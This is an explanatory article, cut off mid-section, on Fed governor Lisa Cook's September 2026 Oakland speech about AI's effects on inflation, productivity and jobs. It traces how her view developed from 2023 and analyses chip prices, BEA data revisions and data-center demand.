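# Lisa Cook's September 2026 speech on AI and the economy

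## The speech and the economy it described

On September 28, 2026, Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, gave a speech in Oakland, California, on how artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting prices, productivity and jobs in the American economy. She said AI is adding to inflation now, may lower it slightly within a few years while putting workers at risk, and should raise living standards in the long run. Her view of the near term conflicts with a common hope that AI will cause a surge in productivity large enough to bring inflation down. *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026) describes this hope and notes that the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, has pointed to such gains.

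According to *Fed Governor Cook to Give Update on AI and the Economy* (2026), the speech was the opening keynote of Oakland Tech Week, cohosted by the Kapor Center, an Oakland organization that works to widen access to the technology industry. The Fed's text, *Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy* (Cook, 2026), opens by thanking "Freada and Mitch", presumably Freada Kapor Klein and Mitch Kapor, the couple behind the center. Cook earned her doctorate in economics at Berkeley, a few miles from the venue. In a May speech at Stanford, *The opportunities and risks AI presents for the economy and financial system* (Cook, 2026), she recalled a student summer program there and a later fellowship at the Hoover Institution. Before joining the Fed in 2022, she was a professor at Michigan State University, where much of her research concerned innovation.

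A Fed governor is one of seven members of the Board of Governors in Washington. The president nominates governors and the Senate confirms them for terms of up to fourteen years. They oversee the twelve regional Reserve Banks, write and enforce rules for banks, and vote on interest rates. In public they speak for themselves, and Cook usually says so. In the first note to a February speech, she describes the views as "my own and not necessarily those of my colleagues" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Oakland speech is likewise her own reading of the economy, not a statement of Fed policy.

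### The Fed's goals and its main instrument

Congress has given the Fed a dual mandate of maximum employment and stable prices. The two goals can conflict because raising interest rates, the usual remedy for inflation, also tends to reduce employment. Cook (2026) said in *Economic Outlook*, a July speech in Washington, that she was watching both sides of the mandate but was more concerned about the risks to inflation.

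The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target range for the federal funds rate, or policy rate, which is the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When every seat is full, the committee has twelve voters, with one vote each: the seven governors (including Cook), the president of the New York Fed, and four presidents of the other regional banks, who take turns. When the policy rate rises, mortgages, car loans and company borrowing tend to cost more, households and firms spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise their prices. The effect takes time and falls on the whole economy, not just the industries where prices are rising.

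The Fed aims for inflation of 2% a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). The index covers what households consume, including some things that others buy for them, such as health insurance from an employer. Core PCE inflation excludes food and energy, whose prices swing so much that a single month's figure can mislead. The better-known consumer price index is similar and comes out earlier each month, but the Fed's target is not based on it.

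Cook forecast "modest disinflation" from AI. Disinflation is a fall in the rate of inflation, so she was predicting that prices would rise more slowly, not that they would fall. For example, if inflation is 3.4% in one year and 2.4% in the next, a basket of goods that starts at $100 costs $103.40 after the first year and about $105.88 after the second.

### Inflation and jobs in September 2026

Cook put total PCE inflation over the 12 months to August at an estimated 3.8% and core inflation at 3.4%. These figures come from Liezel Once's (2026) *Rate outlook darkens as AI and oil compound Fed's challenge*, the fullest press account of the speech. PCE inflation had by then been above the Fed's target for more than five and a half years.

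AI was only one of several forces that had pushed prices up. Oil prices surged after the Iran war began on February 28, as the Miami Herald reported in May, and in Oakland Cook said she expected oil and AI demand together to keep pushing prices up through the end of the year. Tariffs had also raised prices. In an August speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), Cook judged that their effect on the price level was mostly over, even though they still accounted for a good deal of 12-month inflation. Both can be true because a tariff that raises the price level by 1% in a single month, and does nothing afterwards, adds about one percentage point to every 12-month inflation rate for the following year before dropping out.

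The labor market gave less cause for worry. Cook cited an August unemployment rate of 4.1% and a decline in new claims for unemployment benefits. She described unemployment as trending down and the labor market as roughly in balance and gradually improving, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) report *聯儲局丨庫克:AI帶來生產力提升不足以抵消短期通脹壓力*. She also called economic growth over the past year notably resilient, according to *库克称AI已从“降息理由”变“加息论据”*, from the Chinese finance portal 金融界 (2026).

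Households felt worse than those figures suggest. Pay was rising more slowly than prices, and the Conference Board's index of consumer confidence had just fallen to its lowest level since 2014, according to Rugaber's (2026) Associated Press report, *Inflation cooled slightly last month even as consumers stepped up spending*. Even so, consumer spending rose 0.9% in August, or about 0.6% after adjusting for inflation.

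On September 16, twelve days before the speech, the FOMC raised the policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4.00%. It was the first increase in three years. Cook joined the unanimous vote, which aimed for a "timelier" return of inflation to 2%, according to the Reuters report *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* (Saphir, 2026). Officials' projections pointed to one more increase before the end of the year.

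### Why the official figure came in lower

Two days after Cook spoke, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the PCE index, published its figures for August. Both total and core inflation were 0.4 percentage points lower than she had estimated. Most of the gap came from a change in how the BEA measures some prices and from revisions it made to earlier months at the same time, rather than from price movements in August.

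| PCE inflation over 12 months | Total | Core |
|---|---|---|
| July, as first published | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| August, Cook's estimate on September 28 | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| July, as revised on September 30 | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| August, as published on September 30 | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The first July total is the one in CBS News' *July PCE inflation index held at 3.7% annual pace*. The core figures and the revisions are in KSL's *Inflation rises less than expected in August; consumer spending surges*, a Reuters story that the Utah broadcaster carried. (That story prints 2.6% for total inflation in August, which must be a slip, since both Rugaber and Saphir give 3.4%.)

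Each of Cook's estimates was one tenth of a point above the July figure the BEA first published. She was evidently working from the old series and expecting a slight pickup. The BEA then revised July down by three tenths on both measures and reported no pickup for August. So about three tenths of the gap between her estimates and the BEA's August figures come from the revision, and about one tenth comes from a milder August than she had assumed. These amounts are approximate because every figure is rounded to one decimal place.

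The BEA had announced the changes well ahead. They affect three kinds of consumer spending: portfolio management and investment advice, legal services, and computer software and accessories. BEA (2026) explained in August that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had last published its consumer price index for legal services for September 2024. After that, the BEA relied on unpublished values, which did not meet the labor bureau's quality guidelines and had lately moved erratically, so it has replaced them, for 2024 onward, with a composite of producer prices. These are the prices that law firms report charging for services households use.

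Statisticians know how much households spend on portfolio management, but they have to divide that spending into a price and a quantity. Under the old method, the BEA took the price from a producer price index and used it to calculate the quantity. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) describes the reverse procedure, in which the agency first estimates the quantity from a monthly survey of employment in the industry and then calculates the price.

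The choice of method can change measured inflation a good deal. Suppose spending on portfolio management has risen 10% in a year. If the producer price index shows fees up 8%, the quantity has risen by just under 2% (1.10 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.019). If the employment data instead imply a 4% larger quantity, the price has risen by a little under 6% (1.10 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.058). With these invented numbers, the second method, which is the new one, shows lower inflation than the old one, but with other numbers it could show higher inflation. The September update as a whole lowered the recent figures. It combined new methods with new and revised source data and updated seasonal adjustments, according to the summary in BEA's *Latest Articles*.

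Economists also guessed too high, Rugaber reports, expecting 3.7% for August, although they too could have read the BEA's notices. Cook estimated that total inflation was 1.8 percentage points above the target and core inflation 1.4 points above it. The revised official figures reduce those overshoots to 1.4 and 1.0 points, a drop of between a fifth and a third, but inflation is still well above 2%.

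The monthly figures are harder to interpret. Core prices rose 0.1% in July and 0.2% in August, and a steady 0.2% a month would be about 2.4% a year, not far from the target. Total prices rose 0.3% in August, or about 3.7% a year at that pace. Two months is a small sample, and Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank whom Rugaber quotes, said the trend was lower than before but "not improving, either".

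Cook did not discuss the new data when she spoke again that day at a conference on rural investment in Asheville, North Carolina. Saphir reports her saying only that inflation had been "too high for too long" and that she meant to bring it down while preserving the strength of the labor market. In late October, Revell (2026) reported in *Fed's preferred inflation gauge rose in September as third-quarter GDP beats expectations* that the next monthly release showed PCE inflation rising again in September, as Cook had feared.

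### Short, medium and long term

Cook summed up her argument in three chronological stages. In the short term, she said, AI "appears to be adding inflationary pressures to the economy", delaying the return of inflation to 2%. She distinguished two ways this happens. One is a steep rise in the prices of chips, computers and software, which AI companies and their customers are competing to buy. She thought some of this would ease as supply caught up, and that the Fed should not raise interest rates to correct it.

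Cook was more worried that the AI boom could push prices up. Building data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, takes construction workers and energy that the rest of the economy also needs. Electricity and water prices had each risen about 5% over the past year, which she attributed at least partly to the construction. Companies had so far spent only a fraction of the $2 trillion of AI investment they had announced, so most of the demand was still to come. Share prices were also rising, partly because of enthusiasm about AI, and this was encouraging shareholders to spend more. She was concerned that broader price pressures might take over just as those in the AI sector faded.

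Three days later, she said in a conversation with John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, that the pressures from AI construction "may not resolve very quickly" and were among her main concerns for 2027.

Cook expected labor productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, to rise in the medium term as firms learn to use AI. She expected this to provide "modest disinflation within the next few years", but not in time to offset the pressure building in late 2026. Over the same period, she warned, the labor market "will be at risk of entering a painful transition". In Irwin's account, she said there was limited evidence that AI was already causing widespread disruption to jobs.

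She was optimistic that, in the long term, productivity growth from AI "can raise living standards for all Americans". Higher productivity generally raises average living standards because a country that produces more in each hour of work can consume more without working longer. Small differences in the growth rate add up. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years if it grows by 1.5% a year, but in about 28 years if it grows by 2.5%.

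## How Cook's view of AI changed from 2023 to September 2026

In Oakland, Cook updated a view she had developed over at least five earlier speeches, from Toronto in September 2023 to Stanford in May 2026. In all of them she expected AI to make the economy more productive eventually, and from the start she expected the change to be hard on some workers. She did not mention a worry about inflation in the first two speeches. In the third she raised inflation only as a possibility, but by the fifth she was pointing to prices that had already risen.

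### AI as a general-purpose technology

In *Generative AI, Productivity, the Labor Market, and Choice Behavior*, a 2023 speech in Toronto to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of academic economists, Cook said AI's effect on the economy would depend on whether it was "just another app or something more profound". By something more profound she meant a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention, such as electricity, that changes most industries over a long period. Cook said people use such a technology throughout the economy, it keeps improving for a long time, and it makes research and development more productive. The effect on research distinguishes it from products that are merely popular. A washing machine saves a great deal of time but does not help anyone invent things, whereas a computer helps engineers design aircraft, drugs and better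 computers.

She then asked whether generative AI, which produces text or images on request, had these features. She thought it could spread widely because nearly all work involves communication. She was less sure that it would keep improving. Computer chips had improved so regularly that the trend looked like a law of nature, but each generation had required hundreds of scientists and engineers to solve very hard problems. In research, AI might find patterns in data and suggest hypotheses no one had thought of. She called it "promising" as a general-purpose technology and declined to say how fast the transformation would happen.

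Her caution about speed came from the history of electricity. American firms began using the electric dynamo in the 1890s, but it did not raise manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. At first, many factory owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove every machine from a single source. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Cook expected AI to take less time, partly because firms already owned a lot of information technology. They would still have to retrain staff and reorganize to get the full benefit.

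Cook's own research helps explain why she focuses on what firms and workers do with a technology. For one study, she used AI to identify entrepreneurs' demographic characteristics. She and her coauthors found that investors underrate the early prospects of startups with Black founders. If investors overlook good companies, the economy gains less from the same inventions.

Her long-run optimism owes much to the economist Paul Romer's idea-centered theory of growth. Any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, which is not true of a machine. A tool that made all existing work 10% faster would raise output by about 10%, and then growth would return to its old rate, but a tool that sped up the discovery of new ideas could raise the growth rate itself for as long as discovery stayed faster.

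### From a hoped-for brake on prices to a source of inflation

A year later, in Atlanta, Cook was more confident about AI's importance. She said in *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Path Ahead for Productivity* (2024) that AI was "likely to become" a general-purpose technology. She cited an AI model that had reached the silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and a Census Bureau survey in which 5.5% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, up 1.5 percentage points from a year earlier. She also said that data-center construction and semiconductor imports had soared, and took both as signs that wider use was coming. She did not discuss how they might affect prices.

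In Atlanta, she described only one way AI could affect inflation. By raising productivity, it could restrain unit labor costs, which are what firms pay their workers for each unit of output. She hoped that productivity gains would act "as a counterweight to inflation going forward", but she thought they might be modest. Productivity had grown by only about 1.5% a year since the early 2000s, even as smartphones and older kinds of AI spread, and generative AI might simply add another improvement of the same kind. She also expected the gains to come with "long and variable lags", a phrase central bankers normally use for the delay before a change in interest rates affects the economy.

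By July 2025 Cook was calling AI "the next general-purpose technology". In *AI: A Fed Policymaker's View* (Cook, 2025), a speech to the NBER in Cambridge, Massachusetts, she repeated that higher productivity could reduce inflation, but added that AI "could boost prices in the interim" because adopting it might require a surge in investment. A company that builds a data center adds to the demand for workers and materials as soon as construction starts, but the data center adds nothing to what the economy can produce until it is running and customers have learned to use it. Cook attached no figures or dates to the possible rise in prices, and gave it no more weight than the chance that AI would lower inflation.

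At a Boston Fed panel in August, she went further on timing. She said a government considering a trade policy that might raise prices should not count on AI to offset the increases, because the productivity gains "may not come fast enough". American Banker's *Fed's Cook warns against assuming AI will counter inflation* notes that she was not addressing any specific policy, though Trump administration officials were then promoting both AI and tariffs. She made a similar argument in Oakland a year later, but with the AI buildout rather than trade policy as the source of inflation. She did have some hope of earlier gains. Businesses that had frozen other long-term projects were going ahead with AI, and AI companies had told her this might bring the gains much sooner.

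### Jobs and the buildout in early 2026

Cook's next speech in the series, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026), given in Washington in February 2026, was mainly about work. She said AI was bringing what appeared to be "the most significant reorganization of work in generations". In Toronto she had thought firms would likely want more knowledge workers as AI made each one more productive. In Atlanta she had found it hard to imagine entire positions becoming redundant, because most jobs combine many tasks, some of them hard to automate. In Washington, however, she reported that demand for coders had fallen and unemployment among recent graduates had risen. She warned that job losses might come before job gains, and that unemployment might rise without creating slack, in which case lower interest rates could add to inflation.

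The surge in investment had also gone from hypothetical to real. Spending on data centers and chips was soaring even though interest rates were high compared with the previous 20 years, and Cook said this spending was contributing to strong demand. She suggested that it might have raised the neutral rate, but did not link it directly to inflation. The Fed's forecasts already accounted for the effect of data centers on growth, according to Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026).

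At Stanford in May, Cook brought AI investment into her discussion of inflation, saying that demand from it could add "yet another shock" to those from tariffs and the Iran war. Some effects were visible. Chips, other high-tech equipment and software had become much more expensive, and wages in specialized construction trades had picked up. Electricity and water prices had each risen by about 5% over the past year.

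In May 2026, Cook said companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-center plans and had carried out only a small part of them. The figure came from research by Fed economists, who track individual projects. In Oakland in September, she put the figure at $2 trillion. The plans had grown by up to a third if the two totals cover the same things, but they may not. The May figure counts only data centers, while 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, describes the September figure more broadly as AI-related capital spending. Either way, the announced projects were large enough to keep builders and suppliers busy well after 2026.

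Much of the Stanford speech concerned the financial system. Cook chairs the Board's committee on financial stability, and she was concerned that companies were borrowing more to pay for the buildout. The largest technology companies were issuing bonds, while smaller data-center developers were turning to private lenders. A long boom in such debt could become dangerous, though she thought borrowing was unlikely to return to its peak before the 2008 financial crisis. She also discussed trading programs that might all buy or sell at once, losses for lenders to software firms that might lose business to AI, and AI systems that find weaknesses in banks' computers. Some evidence was reassuring. In a laboratory-style experiment by two Fed economists, AI agents were less likely than people to follow the crowd when making investment decisions, which might mean fewer bubbles.

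Share prices matter to both parts of her job. On the Boston panel in 2025, she described the high valuations of AI companies as a risk to financial stability. In Oakland, she also treated rising share prices as a source of inflation.

### From holding rates to raising them

The FOMC cut the policy rate at three consecutive meetings in late 2025, and in January 2026 Cook voted with the majority to hold it steady. Days later, at the Economic Club of Miami, she said the risks were "tilted toward higher inflation". She would not support another cut until she saw more evidence that price pressures were receding, Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed’s Cook says it’s time to ‘wait and see’ on rates*. According to the Federal Reserve's text of the speech, she also thought inflation could resume its decline once the effect of tariffs had passed, provided people continued to expect low inflation.

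By May, Cook had become less sure that temporary shocks would have only temporary effects. After five years of high inflation, firms and workers might start to build it into their prices and wage demands. She still expected inflation to start falling again within months without a rate increase, and she also saw elevated risks to employment. She therefore supported holding the policy rate, but said she was prepared to raise it if inflation did not fall "in a timely manner".

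It did not come soon enough for her. In mid-July she called inflation "simply too high" (Volkova, 2026). At the end of the month she voted to hold rates again, to give recent economic trends more time to play out (Campbell, 2026). In August she said she was ready to raise rates if necessary, a condition she had already stated in May, and in September she acted on it. In Oakland she defended the increase as necessary and said the labor market could withstand more, according to 华尔街见闻.

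| Speech | AI and inflation | AI and jobs | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, September 2023 | Productivity gains let wages rise without pushing up prices | Difficult for some workers, but new jobs will appear | Voted that week to hold at 5.25–5.50% |
| Atlanta, October 2024 | Productivity may restrain inflation in the long run | Tasks change, but few whole jobs disappear | Gave no view in the speech |
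| Cambridge, July 2025 | May lower inflation over time, but raise prices in the interim | Replaces some jobs and creates others | Voted later that month to hold at 4.25–4.50% |
| Washington, February 2026 | Investment is adding to demand | Losses may come before gains | Had voted in January to hold |
| Stanford, May 2026 | Buildout is raising some prices and could add a further shock | No conclusive evidence yet that losses are coming first | Hold, but raise if inflation does not fall soon |
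| Oakland, September 2026 | Adds to inflation now, with modest relief within a few years | Risk of a painful transition | Had voted that month to raise to 3.75–4.00% |

Advisor Perspectives' *Fed's Cook Sees Signs of AI Improving US Labor Productivity* covers the 2023 vote, and American Banker covers the July 2025 vote.

### New reasoning and new data

Cook's reasoning changed most clearly between her Atlanta and Cambridge speeches. In 2024 she knew that data-center construction was soaring, but treated it only as a sign that more firms would soon use AI. By the following summer she was also considering how an investment surge would affect prices before the benefits arrived. Her views on temporary shocks changed too, partly because tariffs and then oil had each raised prices while inflation was still above target. Three days after her Oakland speech, she said the effects of supply shocks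 had been surprisingly persistent, Saphir reported.

Her change on interest rates owes more to the data. She had expected inflation to fall after May, but on the figures available to her it did not. Her estimate of total PCE inflation was 3.8% both at Stanford and in Oakland, and her estimate of core inflation rose from 3.3% to 3.4%. Unemployment fell from 4.3% in April to 4.1% in August, which weakened the case for waiting. The BEA's lower figure for August does not show that inflation had fallen since April, because the April estimate comes from the old series.

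Between May and September, Cook's language about AI's contribution to inflation changed more than the evidence did. In May she said the buildout could add another shock, and in September she said it already appeared to be doing so. Her figure for electricity and water prices was the same both times, so those prices were not accelerating. But announced investment had grown, and she now expected price pressures to broaden later in the year. AI alone cannot explain her vote to raise rates, because at Stanford she had identified gasoline as the main cause of the recent rise in inflation.

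Some coverage overstated the reversal. 金融界 attributes to Cook the view that AI had gone from a reason to cut interest rates to a reason to raise them. 华尔街见闻 has a very similar account, but there the reporter draws the contrast and attributes the hope of rate cuts to the markets. Cook did not argue in any of the five earlier speeches that the Fed should lower rates because of AI.

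## Price rises confined to AI goods

Cook argued against using interest rates to counter the rise in chip, computer and software prices. Her argument depends on the difference between a change in relative prices and a general rise in prices. According to Irwin, she attributed some of the surge to a shift in spending toward AI.

### Relative prices and inflation

A relative price is the price of one good compared with the prices of others. If a laptop costs $1,000 and a restaurant meal costs $50, the laptop costs as much as 20 meals. If both prices rise 10%, as in general inflation, buyers need more dollars, but a laptop still costs as much as 20 meals. If only the laptop's price rises, to $1,200, it costs as much as 24 meals, so its relative price has risen 20%. Some buyers will then wait, and manufacturers have a reason to make more laptops.

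A rise in one relative price still adds to measured inflation unless other prices fall, or rise more slowly, to offset it. Suppose households spend $2 of every $100 on AI-related goods, giving these goods a 2% weight in the price index. If their prices rise 20%, the $100 basket costs 40 cents more, which adds 0.4 percentage points to that year's inflation. If their prices then level off, they add nothing the following year.

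| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related goods | $2.00 | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Everything else, rising 2% a year | $98.00 | $99.96 | $101.96 |
| Whole basket | $100.00 | $102.36 | $104.36 |
| Inflation over the year | | 2.36% | 1.95% |

Once AI goods stop getting more expensive, inflation returns to about 2% without any action by the Fed. Their prices stay at the higher level, so households keep paying the extra 40 cents.

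Cook argued that the price rises affect a narrow group of goods, that supply will respond to them, and that the Fed's tools "are too blunt to target narrow sectors". She concluded that using monetary policy against sector-specific inflation "could be a mistake", Once reports. She also did not think correcting relative prices was the Fed's job.

### How much prices rose

Businesses do most of the investing in AI, so the increases are clearest in producer prices. Producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26.0% in the year to April, the most since the series began in 1984 (O'Trakoun 2026, *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*). Memory chips are especially scarce, and JPMorgan Chase economists estimate that some will cost up to 400% more at the end of 2026 than in 2024 (Rugaber 2026, *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers*).

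Device makers have passed some of their higher component costs on to consumers. In June, Apple raised the price of one MacBook from $1,699 to $1,999 and blamed AI data centers' demand for memory and storage. Microsoft added $100 to the price of its Xbox console, and Sony, Dell and HP also raised prices. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026) concludes that rapid increases in consumer prices for software, computers and other electronics early in the year probably reflected demand for the components that data centers use.

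Consumer price increases vary widely by product. Hoenig (2026), in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*, reports a record rise in the consumer price index (CPI) for software and accessories. RSM's *Muted inflation in July should keep Fed on hold* reports a much smaller rise for computers. Richter (2026), in *Inflation Refuses to Go Back into the Bottle*, gives the figure for the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) category that combines computers and software.

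| Goods | Kind of price | Rise over 12 months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer storage devices | Producer | 32% to June | Hoenig |
| Chips and electronic components | Producer | 26.0% to April | O'Trakoun |
| Application software | Producer | 8.5% to May | O'Trakoun |
| Computers and peripherals | Producer | 7.8% to February | O'Trakoun |
| Software and accessories | Consumer (CPI) | 17% to June | Hoenig |
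| Computers, tablets, accessories and software | Consumer (PCE) | 15.5% to July | Richter |
| Computers and peripherals | Consumer (CPI) | 3.9% to July | RSM |

Consumer prices for computers had risen over a 12-month period only once before in 15 years, at the height of the pandemic, according to Counterpoint Research's *US Inflation Numbers Show Impact of Memory Shortage on PC Prices*. Richter dates the current surge to December 2025 and puts the rise in the combined PCE category at 22% over the eight months to July. That is more than the 12-month figure because prices had been falling before the surge.

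### A narrow group of goods

Computers, peripherals and smart-home assistants make up only 0.301% of the CPI, so a 3.9% rise in their prices adds about 0.01 percentage points to inflation. Software matters more in the PCE index, which the Fed targets. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, a Fed research note (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), puts the category's weight at 1.2% of core PCE but only 0.035% of core CPI.

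The gap comes from how the two agencies estimate spending. For the CPI, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what they spend, and in 2024 households reported spending an average of about $35 a year on software, apps and portable memory. The BEA starts from what businesses say they sell to consumers. Those businesses may be counting software that people buy for work, which would make the PCE weight too high.

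Software and accessories prices rose about 20% between November 2025 and March 2026, an annualized rate of 73%. Over those months, the category added 0.66 percentage points to annualized core PCE inflation, which was 4.4%. (This is less than 73% multiplied by the category's weight because the index formula gives less influence to very large price changes.) Over the full 12 months to March, the category added only about 0.1 points, because software was still getting cheaper for much of that time.

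Some of the measured rise may be an error. The BEA takes its price index for this category from the CPI. That index includes flash drives, but the PCE category does not. Barbarino and colleagues checked online stores and found that prices of the 20 best-selling flash drives had risen about 70% since November. They estimate that removing blank media, such as flash drives and discs, would cut the category's contribution to core inflation from 0.66 to 0.50 percentage points.

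Changes in quality are a harder problem. Statisticians compare the price of the same product from month to month, but a subscription that gains an AI assistant is no longer quite the same product. To allow for this, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive AI models from three companies and found an average improvement of 39% on standard tests over the four months. If a quarter of that improvement carried over to the software people buy, the contribution would fall to 0.24 points, and if half did, to nearly zero. But test scores are a weak guide to what households get from their software, so this adjustment has a weaker basis than the one for flash drives. A model that is better at advanced mathematics adds little to a photo editor, and Barbarino and colleagues themselves consider the 39% probably an upper bound.

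The effect is larger for a broader group of goods. In *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, Mehrotra and Waugh (2026) studied video and information processing equipment, which makes up 2.4% of core PCE. Its prices rose 12.2% in the year to July, adding about 0.3 percentage points to core inflation. From 2015 to 2019, they had fallen 6.5% a year, lowering core inflation by about 0.15 points. Mehrotra and Waugh compare the recent rise with that earlier decline and conclude that AI demand was adding 0.4 points, at least as much as tariffs, which added 0.2 to 0.4.

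That would be about a third of the gap between core inflation, which was then 3.3%, and the 2% target. The estimate is probably high because it attributes everything unusual about the category's prices to AI, including any errors in measuring software prices. All these PCE figures predate September 30, when the BEA changed how it measures software prices.

Other measures of inflation support Cook's view that the rise was narrow. A trimmed mean averages price changes after leaving out the largest rises and falls, while a median takes the price change in the middle. If inflation were equally high across goods and services, both would be close to the core rate. In July, PIMCO's *The Fed Holds Steady but Questions Linger* (2026) put core PCE inflation at about 3.4% and most of these measures between 2.5% and 3.0%. Much of the difference came from software and portfolio management. But even the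 lower measures were above 2%, so AI goods did not account for all of the high inflation.

Evidence also suggests that spending has shifted toward AI more than it has grown overall, as Cook said. The five largest investors in AI data centers spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024 and may spend close to $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). Yet total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018, because the share going into housing has fallen. Growth in AI investment and weakness in housing should change relative prices. General inflation would be a greater concern if housing recovered while AI investment kept growing.

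### How quickly supply can respond

Memory prices have risen so much partly because supply is inelastic in the short run, meaning that output increases little when prices rise. Suppose buyers want 20% more chips at the old price. If each 10% price increase leads factories to make only 1% more chips and buyers to want 4% fewer, the price has to rise about 40% before supply matches demand. At that price, output and demand are both 4% above their original level.

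Once chipmakers have built new plants, they can increase output more when prices rise. If a 10% higher price then leads them to make 16% more chips, the market balances at a price only about 10% above the original, so most of the earlier price increase goes away. But if demand has meanwhile grown by 80% instead of 20%, the price will still be 40% above where it started. Chips then stay expensive but no longer add to inflation.

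Cook did not sound certain that more supply would end the problem. Saphir reports that on October 1 she said she worried about "where the supply bottlenecks are going to be next". Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, was more pessimistic. She told Brown and Irwin (2026), in *SF Fed president*, that the Fed usually expects supply shocks to fade within one to three years, but that relief from this one was "probably further out". She said demand for AI still seemed to be rising.

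Daly based this partly on conversations with companies in her district, which includes Silicon Valley. Some were seeking contracts for future deliveries of memory chips. That is unusual because memory normally loses value quickly, so buyers have little reason to lock in a supply early. Other companies were redesigning their products to use fewer chips. Daly took this as a sign that they expected the shortage to spread, but using fewer chips also reduces demand, which helps end a shortage.

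In July, Rugaber reported more hopeful forecasts that chip prices could peak in 2026 and then decline. Consumer prices may take longer to follow. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI said AI costs were still at an early stage of affecting consumer prices, and many economists expected those costs to add about half a percentage point to core consumer prices by the end of the year.

More chips would not necessarily make software cheaper. Barbarino and colleagues think software prices have risen partly because programs run in data centers, where they compete with AI for capacity. More chips would help with that, but software companies are also changing how they charge, and they may raise subscription prices to cover their costs as customers use AI features more. Because software prices rose much more than computer prices in the CPI, the possibility of such increases weakens the expectation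 that prices will ease as supply catches up.

Prices in the combined PCE category for computers and software rose 1.4% in July, below the average of about 2.5% a month since the surge began, which might have been the start of a slowdown. But computer prices accelerated after Cook's speech, rising at an annualized rate of 25% in the three months to October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). They rose nearly 6% in those three months, more than in the whole year to July. Smartphone prices had their largest increase on record in October, though Apple launched a new phone that month.

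### What interest rates can do about chip prices

Cook's claim that interest rates are too blunt is the best supported of her premises. In the earlier example, AI goods have a 2% weight and their prices rise 20% in a year. To hold total inflation at 2% that year, the Fed would have to reduce inflation in everything else from 2% to about 1.6% by weakening demand for things like cars, restaurant meals and new homes, which have nothing to do with the chip shortage. Because higher rates take time to work, much of the effect might arrive after chip prices had leveled off.

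The companies buying the most chips are also among the least likely to respond to higher interest rates. Daly said the hyperscalers, the large cloud-computing companies behind most of the AI buildout, "aren't very interest rate-sensitive", while high rates have already held back housing investment. The chip market is also international. Less than 5% of the world's capacity to make the two main kinds of memory is in the United States, and American interest rates have only a limited effect on demand elsewhere.

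Hyperscalers may become more sensitive to interest rates as they borrow more, and Daly noted that many other companies investing in AI already are. Higher rates can also reduce total inflation even if chips stay expensive, and Daly supported the September increase for that reason. Cook also voted for it, which is consistent with her argument because she was more worried about AI spending raising costs elsewhere, including in construction and energy.

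Her conclusion is reasonable if the price rises are narrow and temporary, but weaker the longer they last. John Williams said in July that if AI created a "sustained impulse to demand relative to supply", the Fed should not look through it.

### What would show that the rise is not temporary

Continued increases in the prices of AI goods would be evidence against Cook's view, but high prices alone would not, since goods can stay expensive without adding to inflation. If computer and software prices leveled off in January 2027, their contribution to 12-month inflation would shrink over the year and disappear by January 2028. If they were still rising quickly well into 2027, even as chipmakers opened new plants, demand would be growing faster than supply. Longer contracts for memory chips would suggest that buyers expected this to continue.

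Rising prices for other products that contain chips would undermine the claim that the problem is narrow. Daly cites the car industry after the pandemic, when a chip shortage kept manufacturers from finishing vehicles and car prices rose. Median and trimmed-mean inflation would help show whether the shock is spreading. If it is narrow and fading, core inflation should fall toward those measures, but if it is spreading, they should rise toward core inflation.

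One effect on inflation could last even if Cook is right about supply. Before the pandemic, falling prices for electronics and software lowered annual core inflation by about 0.15 percentage points. If those prices stop rising but don't start falling again, core inflation will be about that much higher than if they fell at their old rate.

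## How data-center spending raises prices elsewhere

Besides chips, data centers need electricians, power and water, which hospitals, factories and apartment buildings also need. When AI companies bid for these, other buyers pay more or wait. Cook worried more about this than about the price of chips. She also saw a less direct route to inflation through the wealth effect, in which people spend more when their shares rise in value.

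Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, has a similar concern. Hoffman and Goswami (2026) report in *AI is an inflation problem, Fed's Goolsbee says* that he warned of a "spillover" from AI price spikes into unrelated parts of the economy. In November he said data-center construction and other AI investment were contributing to high inflation, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*. But the channels differ greatly in size, and those with the most visible price rises are not the largest.

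### The size of the buildout

Most of the $2 trillion of announced AI investment that Cook cited was still unspent. Its effect on American prices will depend on how many projects go ahead, how quickly, and how much of the money stays in the country.

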